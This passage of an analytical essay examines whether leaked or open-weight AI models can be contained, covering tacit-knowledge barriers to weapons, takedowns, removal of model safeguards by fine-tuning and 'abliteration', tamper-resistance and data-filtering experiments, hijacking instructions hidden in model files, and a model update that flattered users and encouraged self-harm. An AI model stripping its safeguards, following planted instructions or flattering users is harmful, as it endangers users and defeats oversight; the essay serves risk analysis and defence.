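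### Adapting at each stage of an attack

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues offer a systematic way to look for defences by dividing the path from an AI system to the damage it causes into five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI mostly focus on the first two, which determine what capabilities exist and who can get them. Adaptation means taking both as given and trying to reduce the damage at the later stages.

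One of their examples is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends fraudulent messages tailored to particular people. A company develops a model that writes convincing messages, and the criminal obtains it, perhaps through a leak. The use stage begins when the criminal writes to employees of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs if one of them falls for a message and lets the criminal into the manufacturer's files. The impact comes when the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which uses them to copy a weapon or learn how to defeat it.

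The manufacturer can intervene before each of the last three stages. Hiding its employees' contact details and credibly threatening punishment are both forms of avoidance. If the messages arrive anyway, its defences include training staff to recognise them and letting only a few people open sensitive files, with a colleague's approval. If the criminal gets in, there are two remedies: the manufacturer can keep misleading documents among the real ones, and the government can discourage people with relevant unwritten know-how from working for the foreign state.

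A leak directly changes only the diffusion stage, so all three kinds of adaptation (avoidance, defence and remedy) remain available afterwards. Remedy can limit the damage when a company's files are stolen, but it can do little once an engineered pandemic has killed millions of people. Protection against the worst dangers therefore depends almost entirely on avoidance and defence, which have to be in place before the attack.

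### Whether there is enough time

Preparation may take much longer than a buffer lasts. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its harms. To adapt to AI, governments must identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it works, and new risks may arrive faster than they can do this. Bernardi and colleagues also warn that some damage could be permanent even if it goes unchecked only for a while. Toner accepts that her strategy might fail if AI advances very quickly. She would not be optimistic if several new dangers arrived within a few years, together with economic disruption and international turmoil.

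A leak can also remove all the time defenders would have had between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors. Pilz and colleagues call this time a critical period, and note that publishing a model's weights spreads its capabilities immediately. Defenders lose almost nothing if open equivalents of the leaked model were about to appear anyway, but if the world's best model leaks on the day its developer finishes it, they have only whatever time earlier forecasts gave them. So even if a leak only changes the date, that may be alarming when the model is new.

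People can also improve a model that is already public. Toner mentions that somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes such models much better at hacking. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) therefore counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if people could modify it to become so, and adds that letting a model run longer on a problem can increase its abilities. So a developer could test a model, reasonably conclude that it offers attackers little, and publish weights that turn out to be dangerous a year later. Defenders might then have no buffer for the new ability, because attackers would already have the model.

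Even a long buffer is useless if nobody prepares. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government's record on resilience has been "underwhelming". Resilience needs money from legislators and cooperation among many agencies, companies and local bodies, whereas the president can restrict a few AI companies acting alone. Kapoor and Narayanan hope to fix this by improving the ordinary process of government. They may well be right to try, but a developer deciding whether to release a model has to consider the defences people are likely to build, which may be far weaker than those they could build. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives governments a more self-interested reason to spend the money, since a country's long-run advantage from AI depends on its gains minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption.

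Toner's argument covers only people who misuse AI. She writes that humanity has a lot of experience adapting to criminals' use of new tools but none with machines more capable than people, so she is much less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control. Kapoor and Narayanan worry more about misuse than about loss of control, but in *AI as Normal Technology* they acknowledge that efforts to reduce the two risks conflict. Some of the measures they favour, such as encouraging open releases and making AI widely available for defence, could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

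### Whether delay can be more than temporary

Both camps value delay. Toner supports short delays, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting advanced models may help in the short run and that testing them before release could give defenders more time. Toner has found that many advocates of nonproliferation, when she presses them, want to delay open releases by only a year or two. She thinks Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception and want to prevent proliferation indefinitely. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a middle position, in which developers make a model more or less open according to the evidence of its safety, while society invests in preparedness.

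The disagreement is over whether delay can last. A capability gets cheaper because manufacturers keep improving chips and researchers keep improving methods, and governments could in principle stop them. Under the scheme Barnett describes, states would ban training runs above a certain size, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They would also have to restrict research that made training more efficient, because otherwise they could probably restrain AI progress for only a few months. Each state would need to verify that its rivals were complying. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept such inspections today, but notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

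Barnett and Toner largely agree about what happens once a dangerous model is public. The model needs so few chips to run that containing it would mean policing even very small groups of chips. Barnett considers both the release of such a model and progress in training methods almost impossible to reverse. Toner concludes that people should prepare for wide access, while Barnett concludes that governments should prevent anyone from training the model. Kapoor and Narayanan would see restrictions on research as an example of the growing state power they warn about.

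As long as AI research continues freely, other developers will probably reproduce a leaked capability, and the main question is how soon. If governments managed to halt development, nobody else would be about to build an equivalent, so a leaked model could give attackers a capability they would otherwise not have had at all.

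## The case that information alone is not a capability

The third view is that a leak may not give attackers a capability at all. A leak spreads information, but doing large-scale harm usually also takes skill, materials, equipment, money and an organisation that can put them together. A stolen blueprint for a nuclear weapon, for example, doesn't provide the other things a country needs to build one. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists some of these, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, specialists in several sciences, and institutions that can manage a large construction project.

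People who hold this view can accept that leaked files are permanent while denying that the ability to use them is. Each new group has to build that ability for itself, and can lose it if it stops practising. Governments can also control the other things a group needs after a leak, which makes the leak less final than it looks.

### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

Long before Bostrom claimed that people cannot uninvent a technology, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons could be uninvented in an important though qualified sense.

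The argument depends on the difference between explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, and tacit knowledge, which is skill gained by practice that written instructions do not fully convey. People learn to ride a bicycle, for example, by practicing rather than by reading a textbook. People usually pass on tacit knowledge by working side by side, so it is lost if the last practitioners retire without training anyone. If nobody designed or built nuclear weapons for about two generations, the documents would survive, but engineers would have to rediscover much of the tacit knowledge.

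*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) reprints evidence that information alone is not a capability, beginning with the first atomic bomb. By early 1943, physicists understood the basic idea, and Eugene Wigner thought designing the bomb would be easy once they had the plutonium. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

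MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. By the 1980s the laboratories had computer programs of up to a million lines for simulating nuclear explosions, but the designers insisted that these were only approximations and that knowing when to trust them took judgement. By one estimate, a new designer with a good background in physics needed five years to become useful. One designer tried to write a secret textbook of weapons design but failed because the subject was "too dynamic". The designers had a motive for emphasising judgement, since many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests and they developed their judgement through testing. However, the laboratories' computer specialists, who had more reason to defend the programs, did not claim that the programs were enough.

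The Soviet atomic bomb project tested how much a stolen design helps. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the bomb that would destroy Nagasaki, and Soviet scientists set out to copy it. Although they included some of the best physicists in Europe and Stalin gave their work top priority, they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original, according to Mackenzie and Spinardi in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* Part of the delay came from having to build an industry that could produce plutonium, which had nothing to do with the scientists' skill. But Yuli Khariton, the project's scientific leader, recalled that his team also had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments.

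Equipment doesn't replace skill either. From the mid-1970s, Iraq bought much of the machinery and software it needed for a nuclear weapon from Western companies, but it still had no finished bomb design by 1991. A shortage of skilled people was one of the main reasons, though an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also disabled the reactor that Iraq may have been counting on for plutonium.

MacKenzie and Spinardi accept several limits to their argument. Later builders know that a bomb is possible and which general approaches work, which saves them from many false starts. They can learn some of the relevant skills in the civilian nuclear industry. And since almost every known programme was meant to produce a sophisticated arsenal, nobody can be sure how much skill a crude device would take. Designing a bomb on paper is also easier than building one. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic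 Bomb* describes a secret American experiment in which three young physicists, chosen for their ignorance of the subject, were asked to design a bomb using only unclassified information. Uninventing the bomb would also take more than losing tacit knowledge, which Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats as one part of dismantling a whole system of materials, skills and institutions.

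### Why well-funded biological programmes struggled

Biological weapons are a harder test for the third view, because most of the equipment has civilian uses and is on general sale. Even so, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, finds that programmes rarely achieved the expected results, however much they spent. She studied the large American and Soviet programmes and the smaller secret ones of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

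She explains these results partly by the difficulty of acquiring the right skills. Civilian expertise in biology does not transfer easily to weapons, and because living organisms are unpredictable, experience with one agent helps little with another. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she gives the example of Vector, a Soviet laboratory founded in the 1970s. Its director was a famous smallpox expert, its staff included leading virologists, and scientists from an existing weapons laboratory trained them. It still took the staff about five years to learn weapons work.

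The other obstacle was organisation. People have to work together to share tacit knowledge, but the managers of a secret programme keep them apart to avoid detection. An earlier article, *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012), concludes that secrecy makes every other difficulty worse. Interest in these weapons spread more easily than the ability to make them, and warnings about them were what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a review of the book, repeats an admission by al-Qaeda's deputy leader that the group considered biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to produce.

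One reviewer, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, admires the book but objects that it never defines success. An army wants a weapon that is precise, predictable and safe for its own soldiers, but a terrorist may not care about any of this. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk, and Hymans thinks it might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown towards the town. According to the book, the Soviet Union did not begin large-scale tests of its anthrax weapon until the late 1980s. The history is therefore good evidence that reliable military weapons are hard to make, but weaker evidence that mass killing is hard.

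### What it takes to run a leaked model

Using a leaked AI model also takes equipment and skill. If each weight takes up one byte, a model with a trillion weights fills a terabyte of memory, roughly thirty times what a top gaming graphics card holds. Running it at a useful speed requires a server with several specialised chips, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and someone who knows how to set it up. Retraining the model takes more equipment and skill than running it.

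For this reason, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect the danger from the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote the framework together with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in this conclusion. But they also warn that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download without doing the difficult work themselves. They therefore recommend judging a model by what a well-resourced group could make of it, and treating a given level of ability as more dangerous in an open-weight model than in a closed one.

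The barrier is also lower than the price of a server suggests, because cloud companies rent suitable machines by the hour. A criminal group could run a single copy and sell access to hundreds of customers who own only a laptop.

The hardware barrier, such as it is, gets lower every year as smaller models catch up. *From AGI to ASI* gave a fourfold drop per year as its lowest rate for running costs. If the hardware for a given capability gets cheaper at that rate, an ability that needs a $400,000 server today will need about $6,000 of equipment in three years, the price of a powerful home computer. A leak may speed this up through distillation, because someone with the weights can generate as much output as they can pay for and train a smaller model on it. Some abilities may need a very large model whatever the training method. For the rest, expensive hardware only gives defenders another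 adaptation buffer.

### The reply that a model is more than a blueprint

The main reply to the third view is that its historical evidence concerns documents and machinery, which cannot answer questions as a model can. The Soviet scientists could not question Fuchs's description when a part cracked. Someone with a capable model can ask follow-up questions, have a step explained more simply, or upload a photograph of a failed attempt and ask what went wrong. If the model is connected to other software, it can also do some of the work itself.

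How much of the missing skill a model can supply depends on why the skill is tacit. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, following the sociologist Harry Collins, distinguishes two kinds of tacit skill, as Eden and colleagues explain. Experts could put the first kind into words, but only direct contact with a learner brings it out. A model trained on millions of documents and able to monitor a beginner for mistakes might supply much of this. The second kind is unconscious or too complex to describe, and people acquire it only by working together for a long time. A model can't convey this kind in words, but it may find another method that doesn't require the skill.

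The reply is consistent with MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence. They admit that what the physicists at Los Alamos lacked may have been explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy, and a small group could consult a model on all of these fields. The group could also avoid some of the problems that secrecy caused in the biological programmes, because it would need to recruit fewer specialists. If it ran the model on its own computer, it could get advice without adding people who had to be kept apart from the other members and might talk to the police.

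The reply is strongest for work that people do entirely on a computer. In the 1990s, MacKenzie and Spinardi considered tacit knowledge a major obstacle to putting human expertise into machines. Developers have since got around much of this obstacle by training models on examples instead of giving them written rules. Nobody can write out what a model's weights contain as a set of instructions, which is also true of tacit knowledge. But the uninvention argument depends on skill being hard to copy and easy to lose, and anyone can copy weights, which do not fade with disuse. A thief who stole Mythos Preview's weights would have gained much of a skilled hacker's ability, although finding a flaw is only part of attacking a real target.

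The third view is more convincing for physical weapons. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers can use AI without the slow reorganisation that companies go through, but point out that a biological attack still requires materials, specialised equipment and tacit know-how. According to George Mason University's (2024) summary, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley holds that new tools, including AI, create problems that take new expertise to solve.

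She told Hear This Idea about a researcher from Belgium who spent a year in a New York laboratory learning to prepare a cell extract. He eventually succeeded, but could not repeat the work at home, perhaps because the water was different. A model might have suggested checking the water, but somebody would still have had to run the tests and repeat the preparation until it worked. Such tasks may become less of an obstacle as laboratories automate them. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a mostly favourable summary of her book, disagrees with her optimism that future biotechnology will leave the barriers largely intact.

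### Evidence that would decide the question

The two sides disagree about what beginners could do with a model's help. If hands-on skill is the main barrier, a capable model should help beginners answer written questions but not succeed at laboratory work, and most of the practical benefit should go to people who are already skilled. If a model can stand in for a teacher, beginners should be able to complete whole practical tasks, and more of them should succeed with each generation of models. Uplift trials can test this, provided the participants do the physical work, have months to learn from their mistakes, and use a model without safeguards, as the holder of a leaked copy would.

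Ordinary laboratories could supply evidence without handling anything dangerous. Researchers often visit another laboratory to learn a difficult method, as the Belgian researcher did. If more of them begin to succeed with only published instructions and a model's advice, tacit knowledge has become less of a barrier. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is probably right about weapons too if researchers still have to travel.

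The rarity of successful attacks is weaker evidence because few groups have tried to make biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo's failure in the 1990s is also little evidence of what a similar group could do with a capable model. One success by a small group with no relevant training would be strong evidence against the third view.

The hardware barrier is easier to measure. Testers can record how long it takes for a model that runs on a home computer to match a much larger one at a particular dangerous task. If the usual delay is a year, a leak that only well-resourced groups can exploit today will be exploitable by almost anyone in a year.

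## Whether released models can be recalled or made harmless

Someone who cannot afford to run a leaked model today may be able to in a year or two, so it matters whether anyone can withdraw or disable the copies before then. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month from a single website.

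A release could still be partly reversible. Websites can make copies harder to find, developers can try to build models that are useless for dangerous tasks, and governments can restrict the computers that run them. None of these measures recalls a model as completely as OpenAI recalled its update, but each might stop some people from misusing it.

### Takedowns

Hugging Face is the best-known website for sharing open-weight models. In July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored", indicating that somebody had removed their safeguards. The news site Transformer reported this on 11 November in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could be used for cyber attacks*, which 何 (2026) summarised for Taiwanese readers in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. Hugging Face's rules forbid models meant to damage computer systems, break into them or write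 malicious code. In early October it removed a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive cyber operations. Other models from the same uploader stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

The removed model was easy to identify because its uploader advertised it for attacks. A more careful uploader could describe the same file as a research tool, which many such files are. According to 何, the security expert Alan Woodward sees clear risks in giving these models away but accepts that professionals use them to investigate software flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor who studies technology ethics, thinks the benefits are too small to justify the risks. Hugging Face therefore has to judge both what a model can do and what it is for, across a huge number of files. Casper and colleagues note that such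 sites struggle to find the models that break their rules, partly because testing each one takes so much computing power.

Copies of a model can remain available even when nobody opposes a takedown. In November 2026, a security firm found five collections of model files on Hugging Face that contained malware or hidden instructions for hijacking AI agents. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). That day, one of the files was still available on another service, Ollama, which showed 173 downloads. The takedown also did not remove copies that people had already downloaded, although they had good reason to delete them.

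KIberblick recognised the file on Ollama by its checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Websites could share lists of checksums and block exact copies automatically. But any change to a model changes its checksum, and users constantly retrain and compress models. Casper and colleagues describe statistical methods that can infer from two models' weights whether one descends from the other. These could help a website find altered copies, but only among files it can inspect. Takedowns, like the copyright notices Meta sent after the LLaMA leak, can remove public links but not private copies.

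### How a published technique became a common tool

Many of the 6,500 models are labeled "abliterated", which refers to a technique that stops a model from refusing requests while preserving most of its other abilities. Researchers published the underlying work openly, and programmers turned it into free software. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote one such program, told Transformer that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, with its safeguards removed, complied with every harmful request in a test.

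Publishing the technique did little direct harm, and it helped researchers understand why models refuse. But people can now use public software to remove the safeguards from many new models soon after release, so a developer that publishes weights has to assume that a version without safeguards will follow, even if nobody has yet shown interest in making one. If Hugging Face deleted all 6,500 modified models, people could still recreate most of them from the original models and the software, both of which are public.

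Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. SaferAI, a nonprofit that tests models, gave Z.AI's GLM-5.2 a set of hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible military uses, and the model refused none of them. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Another nonprofit, FAR.AI, found hundreds of ways to make two closed models answer almost anything, but their developers can fix each weakness for all users at once.

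### Why refusal training is shallow

Safeguards are so easy to remove because developers add them after a model has acquired most of its knowledge. The model acquires that knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict trillions of tokens of text. Developers then train it on a far smaller set of examples to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This second stage mostly changes when the model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge itself in the weights, so a little more training can undo the safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study that compares the result of the second stage to a thin "wrapper" around the model's capabilities.

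Further training can remove a model's safeguards by accident. O'Brien and colleagues took a model with a safeguard that scrambles its processing of dangerous biology, and trained it further on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. The safeguard soon stopped working. Many companies retrain models on their own documents, so they could remove a safeguard without meaning to.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards more durable, a property called tamper resistance. One approach is unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose a particular kind of knowledge. The results have been disappointing. Inventors of new safeguards often report that these survive training on thousands of examples or more, but Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the same safeguards, the best last only a few hundred training steps. In each step, a program shows the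 model a batch of examples and adjusts its weights slightly.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with safeguards designed to resist tampering. They tried nine kinds of modification on each model and searched for the most effective settings. With at least one modification, every model scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how fully a model complies with harmful requests. They counted only modifications that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth, because a compliant but incompetent model is less dangerous. The models had at most 8 billion weights each, much smaller than the leading ones. Still, the result makes it unwise to rely on a safeguard just because its inventors could not break it.

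### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tried instead to keep a model from ever learning dangerous information, so that an attacker would have no hidden knowledge to uncover and would have to teach the model from the beginning. They tested this with biology that could help someone make a weapon.

O'Brien and colleagues began by filtering the training data. A program searched every document for terms from a long list and flagged any document containing at least two of them. In the strictest version of the experiment, they discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents for the main stage of training and 9.36% of those for a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents for the final stage and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

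O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models with a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they left out questions that other models could answer without seeing the question. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the four answers side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They scored about the same as an unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading.

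Next, they tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, using 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this training as models protected by the best existing methods. Training on Wikipedia, which had undone the earlier safeguard, had no effect on their knowledge of biological threats.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well on them when they could read the relevant summary first. A model that can search the web or open a user's files could therefore use knowledge that its developer had filtered out. Adding the scrambling safeguard made the models worse at using such summaries, but no combination of defences stopped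 an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the text.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that if dangerous text is easy to find, people could read it without a model, so the model adds little. This is only partly convincing, because a beginner may not understand a technical paper, and a model that can explain it would help. But Casper and colleagues point out that experts search for information better than beginners do, and that a model that lacks knowledge of a subject may also search less well. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

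Filtering also seems to work better for dangers that depend on specialised knowledge found in a fairly small share of documents. It has done little to stop models from producing abusive text, which takes no special knowledge. One attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective, so the details of the method probably matter a lot. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering could limit hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge of software. Removing it would also make a model worse at finding and repairing flaws.

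### The cost of putting it back

O'Brien and colleagues admit that ten thousand steps of training is not much of an obstacle. Anyone who can run a hundred steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models would take about ten hours on a single high-end chip and cost about $50.

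Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran a similar experiment on models that read the building blocks of proteins instead of words. They trained models of several sizes, up to 3 billion weights, with and without proteins from viruses. Filtering worked better as the models grew. Unfiltered models became much better with size at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, while filtered models improved only 36% as much. On other proteins, filtered models improved 99% as much as unfiltered ones. But further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and cost no more than about $80 even for the largest model.

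A developer can also train a model against dangerous knowledge during pretraining. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested this using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step in the opposite direction, which made the model slightly worse at predicting medical text. For a model with about a billion weights, an attacker needed 20 times as much further training to restore the medical knowledge as after filtering alone. For the smallest model, about a ninth of the size, the factor was only 3. The method did little harm to general abilities, though it also removed some knowledge of biology.

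The improvement is large in relative terms, but the amount of training that an attacker needs is still tiny:

| Experiment | Tokens needed to restore the knowledge | Share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues: filtering | up to 305 million | 0.06% |
| Maiwald and colleagues: filtering, largest model | up to about 1.3 billion | 0.4% |
| Glarou and Jaggi: filtering, largest model | 0.1 million | 0.0005% |
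| Glarou and Jaggi: filtering and suppression, largest model | 2.1 million | 0.01% |

The rows do not show which method is best, because O'Brien and colleagues measured how well a model answered questions, while the figures for the other two experiments are based on how well it predicted text, an ability that may recover much sooner. But in all three experiments, restoring the knowledge took less than half of one percent of the work of training the model.

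Researchers also disagree about how a model's size affects the difficulty of undoing data filtering. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that larger models needed less further training, as a share of the original computation, to recover what filtering had removed. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for protein models. The largest model in any of these experiments had 6.9 billion weights, while leading open-weight models may have a trillion, so neither trend is a reliable guide to the models people worry about most.

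In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question whether filtering creates an obstacle at all. They prove that two models can contain equally little information about a subject and still learn it at very different speeds. They also made a change to a *Deep Ignorance* model that took little compute and made the model much faster to retrain without altering its behaviour. After 293 steps of retraining, it scored 69.3% on the questions it was retrained on, about the same as an unfiltered model. They could also slow the unfiltered model's retraining until it seemed more resistant than the filtered one.

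These were short runs, with three repetitions of each, and the altered model still did somewhat worse than the unfiltered one on questions it had not been trained on (54% against 60%). Filtering still helps, because the filtered model lacks the knowledge when it is released, which is enough to stop a user who never retrains it. But the results suggest that a developer cannot assume every attacker will need at least as many training steps as one experiment took.

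The main obstacle may be finding the text to train on. The public questions and documents that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to develop, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect and would require experts. Maiwald and colleagues' low prices apply only to an attacker who already has suitable data. Filtering therefore has a better chance against a small group than the computing costs suggest. But as with removing safeguards, one group can do the work and publish the result for everyone else.

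### Controlling chips and hosting

Once copies of a model are public and an attacker can restore whatever the developer left out, the remaining option is to control something people need to use the model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints, meaning places where a few suppliers control something many users need. For AI models, the obvious candidates are chips and the companies that run models for others.

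Once a model's weights are published, a government can no longer restrict access to the model by controlling the weights. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, one company controlled the model. The government could also undo the order, and did so after nearly three weeks, when Anthropic had agreed to further safeguards, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). No company could carry out such an order for an open-weight model. The US Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of the weights of very large closed models, but not of open-weight ones.

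China has taken a similar approach. Its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026, but the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). China could still discourage future releases, but that would not affect models already released. President Xi Jinping called for openness in a July speech, but also for security and control, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance them.

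The AI reporter Tony Peng argues that an American ban on published weights "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers", since people abroad would download them anyway. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* quotes Peng and compares his argument to the claim that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. It replies that safety reviews are pointless unless governments can restrict the models that fail them. Peng is probably right about determined users in other countries, but many people who misuse a model are not determined, and some would give up if no ordinary website or company offered it.

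Chip controls do little to stop a small group that can buy or rent a single server. They help most when the danger depends on scale, such as when attackers run thousands of copies of a model to search many programs for flaws.

Regulating hosting companies is a more promising way to limit ordinary misuse. Most people don't own a suitable server, so they use large open-weight models through companies that run them. These companies control access much as the developer of a closed model does. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes China's strategy as giving the weights away and selling the products and services around them. If most of the revenue comes from those products and services, many users will deal with a company that some government can regulate, perhaps by making it liable for foreseeable misuse.

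Companies that rent out computers and leave the software to the customer are harder to regulate. They usually don't know which model a customer is running, and they would have to inspect private files to find out. An American proposal would have made cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models, but it never took effect. Even a strict rule would not apply to providers in countries that refused to cooperate, or to anyone with their own hardware.

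Together, these controls could leave most copies of a very large model unused for a while, because few people who downloaded it would have anywhere to run it. But this would only lengthen the adaptation buffer that expensive hardware already provides.

### Deletion, restriction and omission

Deleting every copy of a stolen model is realistic only in the first hours after the theft, if the police can find the thief's computers and the thief has not passed the model on.

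Takedowns and hosting rules reduce casual access, but how much that helps depends on the danger. If a model helps people commit fraud, a takedown that discourages nine in ten of them may prevent most of the harm. If one group could use the model to kill millions of people, a takedown helps much less, because that group is likely to be among the one in ten who keep looking. Bostrom makes this point about people who would cause a catastrophe even if they would suffer greatly for it themselves.

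Leaving a capability out of a model by filtering its training data affects every copy, including those on private computers. But the developer has to decide to do this before training, so it can't be used to recall a released model or to remove a danger the developer failed to foresee.

Developers can also avoid full publication. Casper and colleagues describe a split release, in which users download most of a model but need the developer's server for the rest. The developer could then switch the model off unless someone had reconstructed the missing part, which attackers can easily do if it is small. Constant communication with the server also makes the model slower. Developers could instead publish an encrypted model that works only with their help, but this is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, which are thousands of times too small.

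These precautions work much better for planned releases than for leaks. A developer may want its best model to include knowledge of dangerous biology or hacking for trusted scientists and security experts to use. Maiwald and colleagues mention a technique that concentrates this knowledge in a small part of the weights. The developer can then delete that part from the public version and keep the complete model for approved users, but a thief would try to steal the complete model.

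## How soon others would have had the same capability

A stolen model is most useful to attackers when nobody else is about to publish a similar one. LLaMA's weights appeared on 4chan on 3 March 2023, and Meta published the weights of a better model, Llama 2, on 18 July. The leak therefore brought wide access forward by four and a half months at most.

Until an equivalent model appears, people can only estimate how much sooner a new leak gives others the capability. They base the estimate on the usual lag between closed models and the open-weight models that match them. The date of the leak also matters. If open-weight models usually catch up six months after a closed model's release, a leak five months after release brings wide access forward by one month. If the model is instead stolen on the day its training ends, two months before its planned release, the leak brings access forward by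 eight months.

### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). Developers don't all use the same benchmarks, and some benchmarks are much harder than others, so a simple average of scores would be misleading. Epoch instead uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which estimates a capability C for every model and a difficulty D for every benchmark at the same time. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

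1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A program adjusts all these numbers until the expected scores fit the real ones as closely as possible. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had lagged behind the most advanced models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. They scored an average of 7 points lower, similar to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.

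Epoch AI used a slightly different method in May 2026. For each day since 1 January, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months. This is only weak evidence that open-weight models were falling further behind, because four months is well within the uncertainty of the earlier estimate and the change of method could explain the difference.

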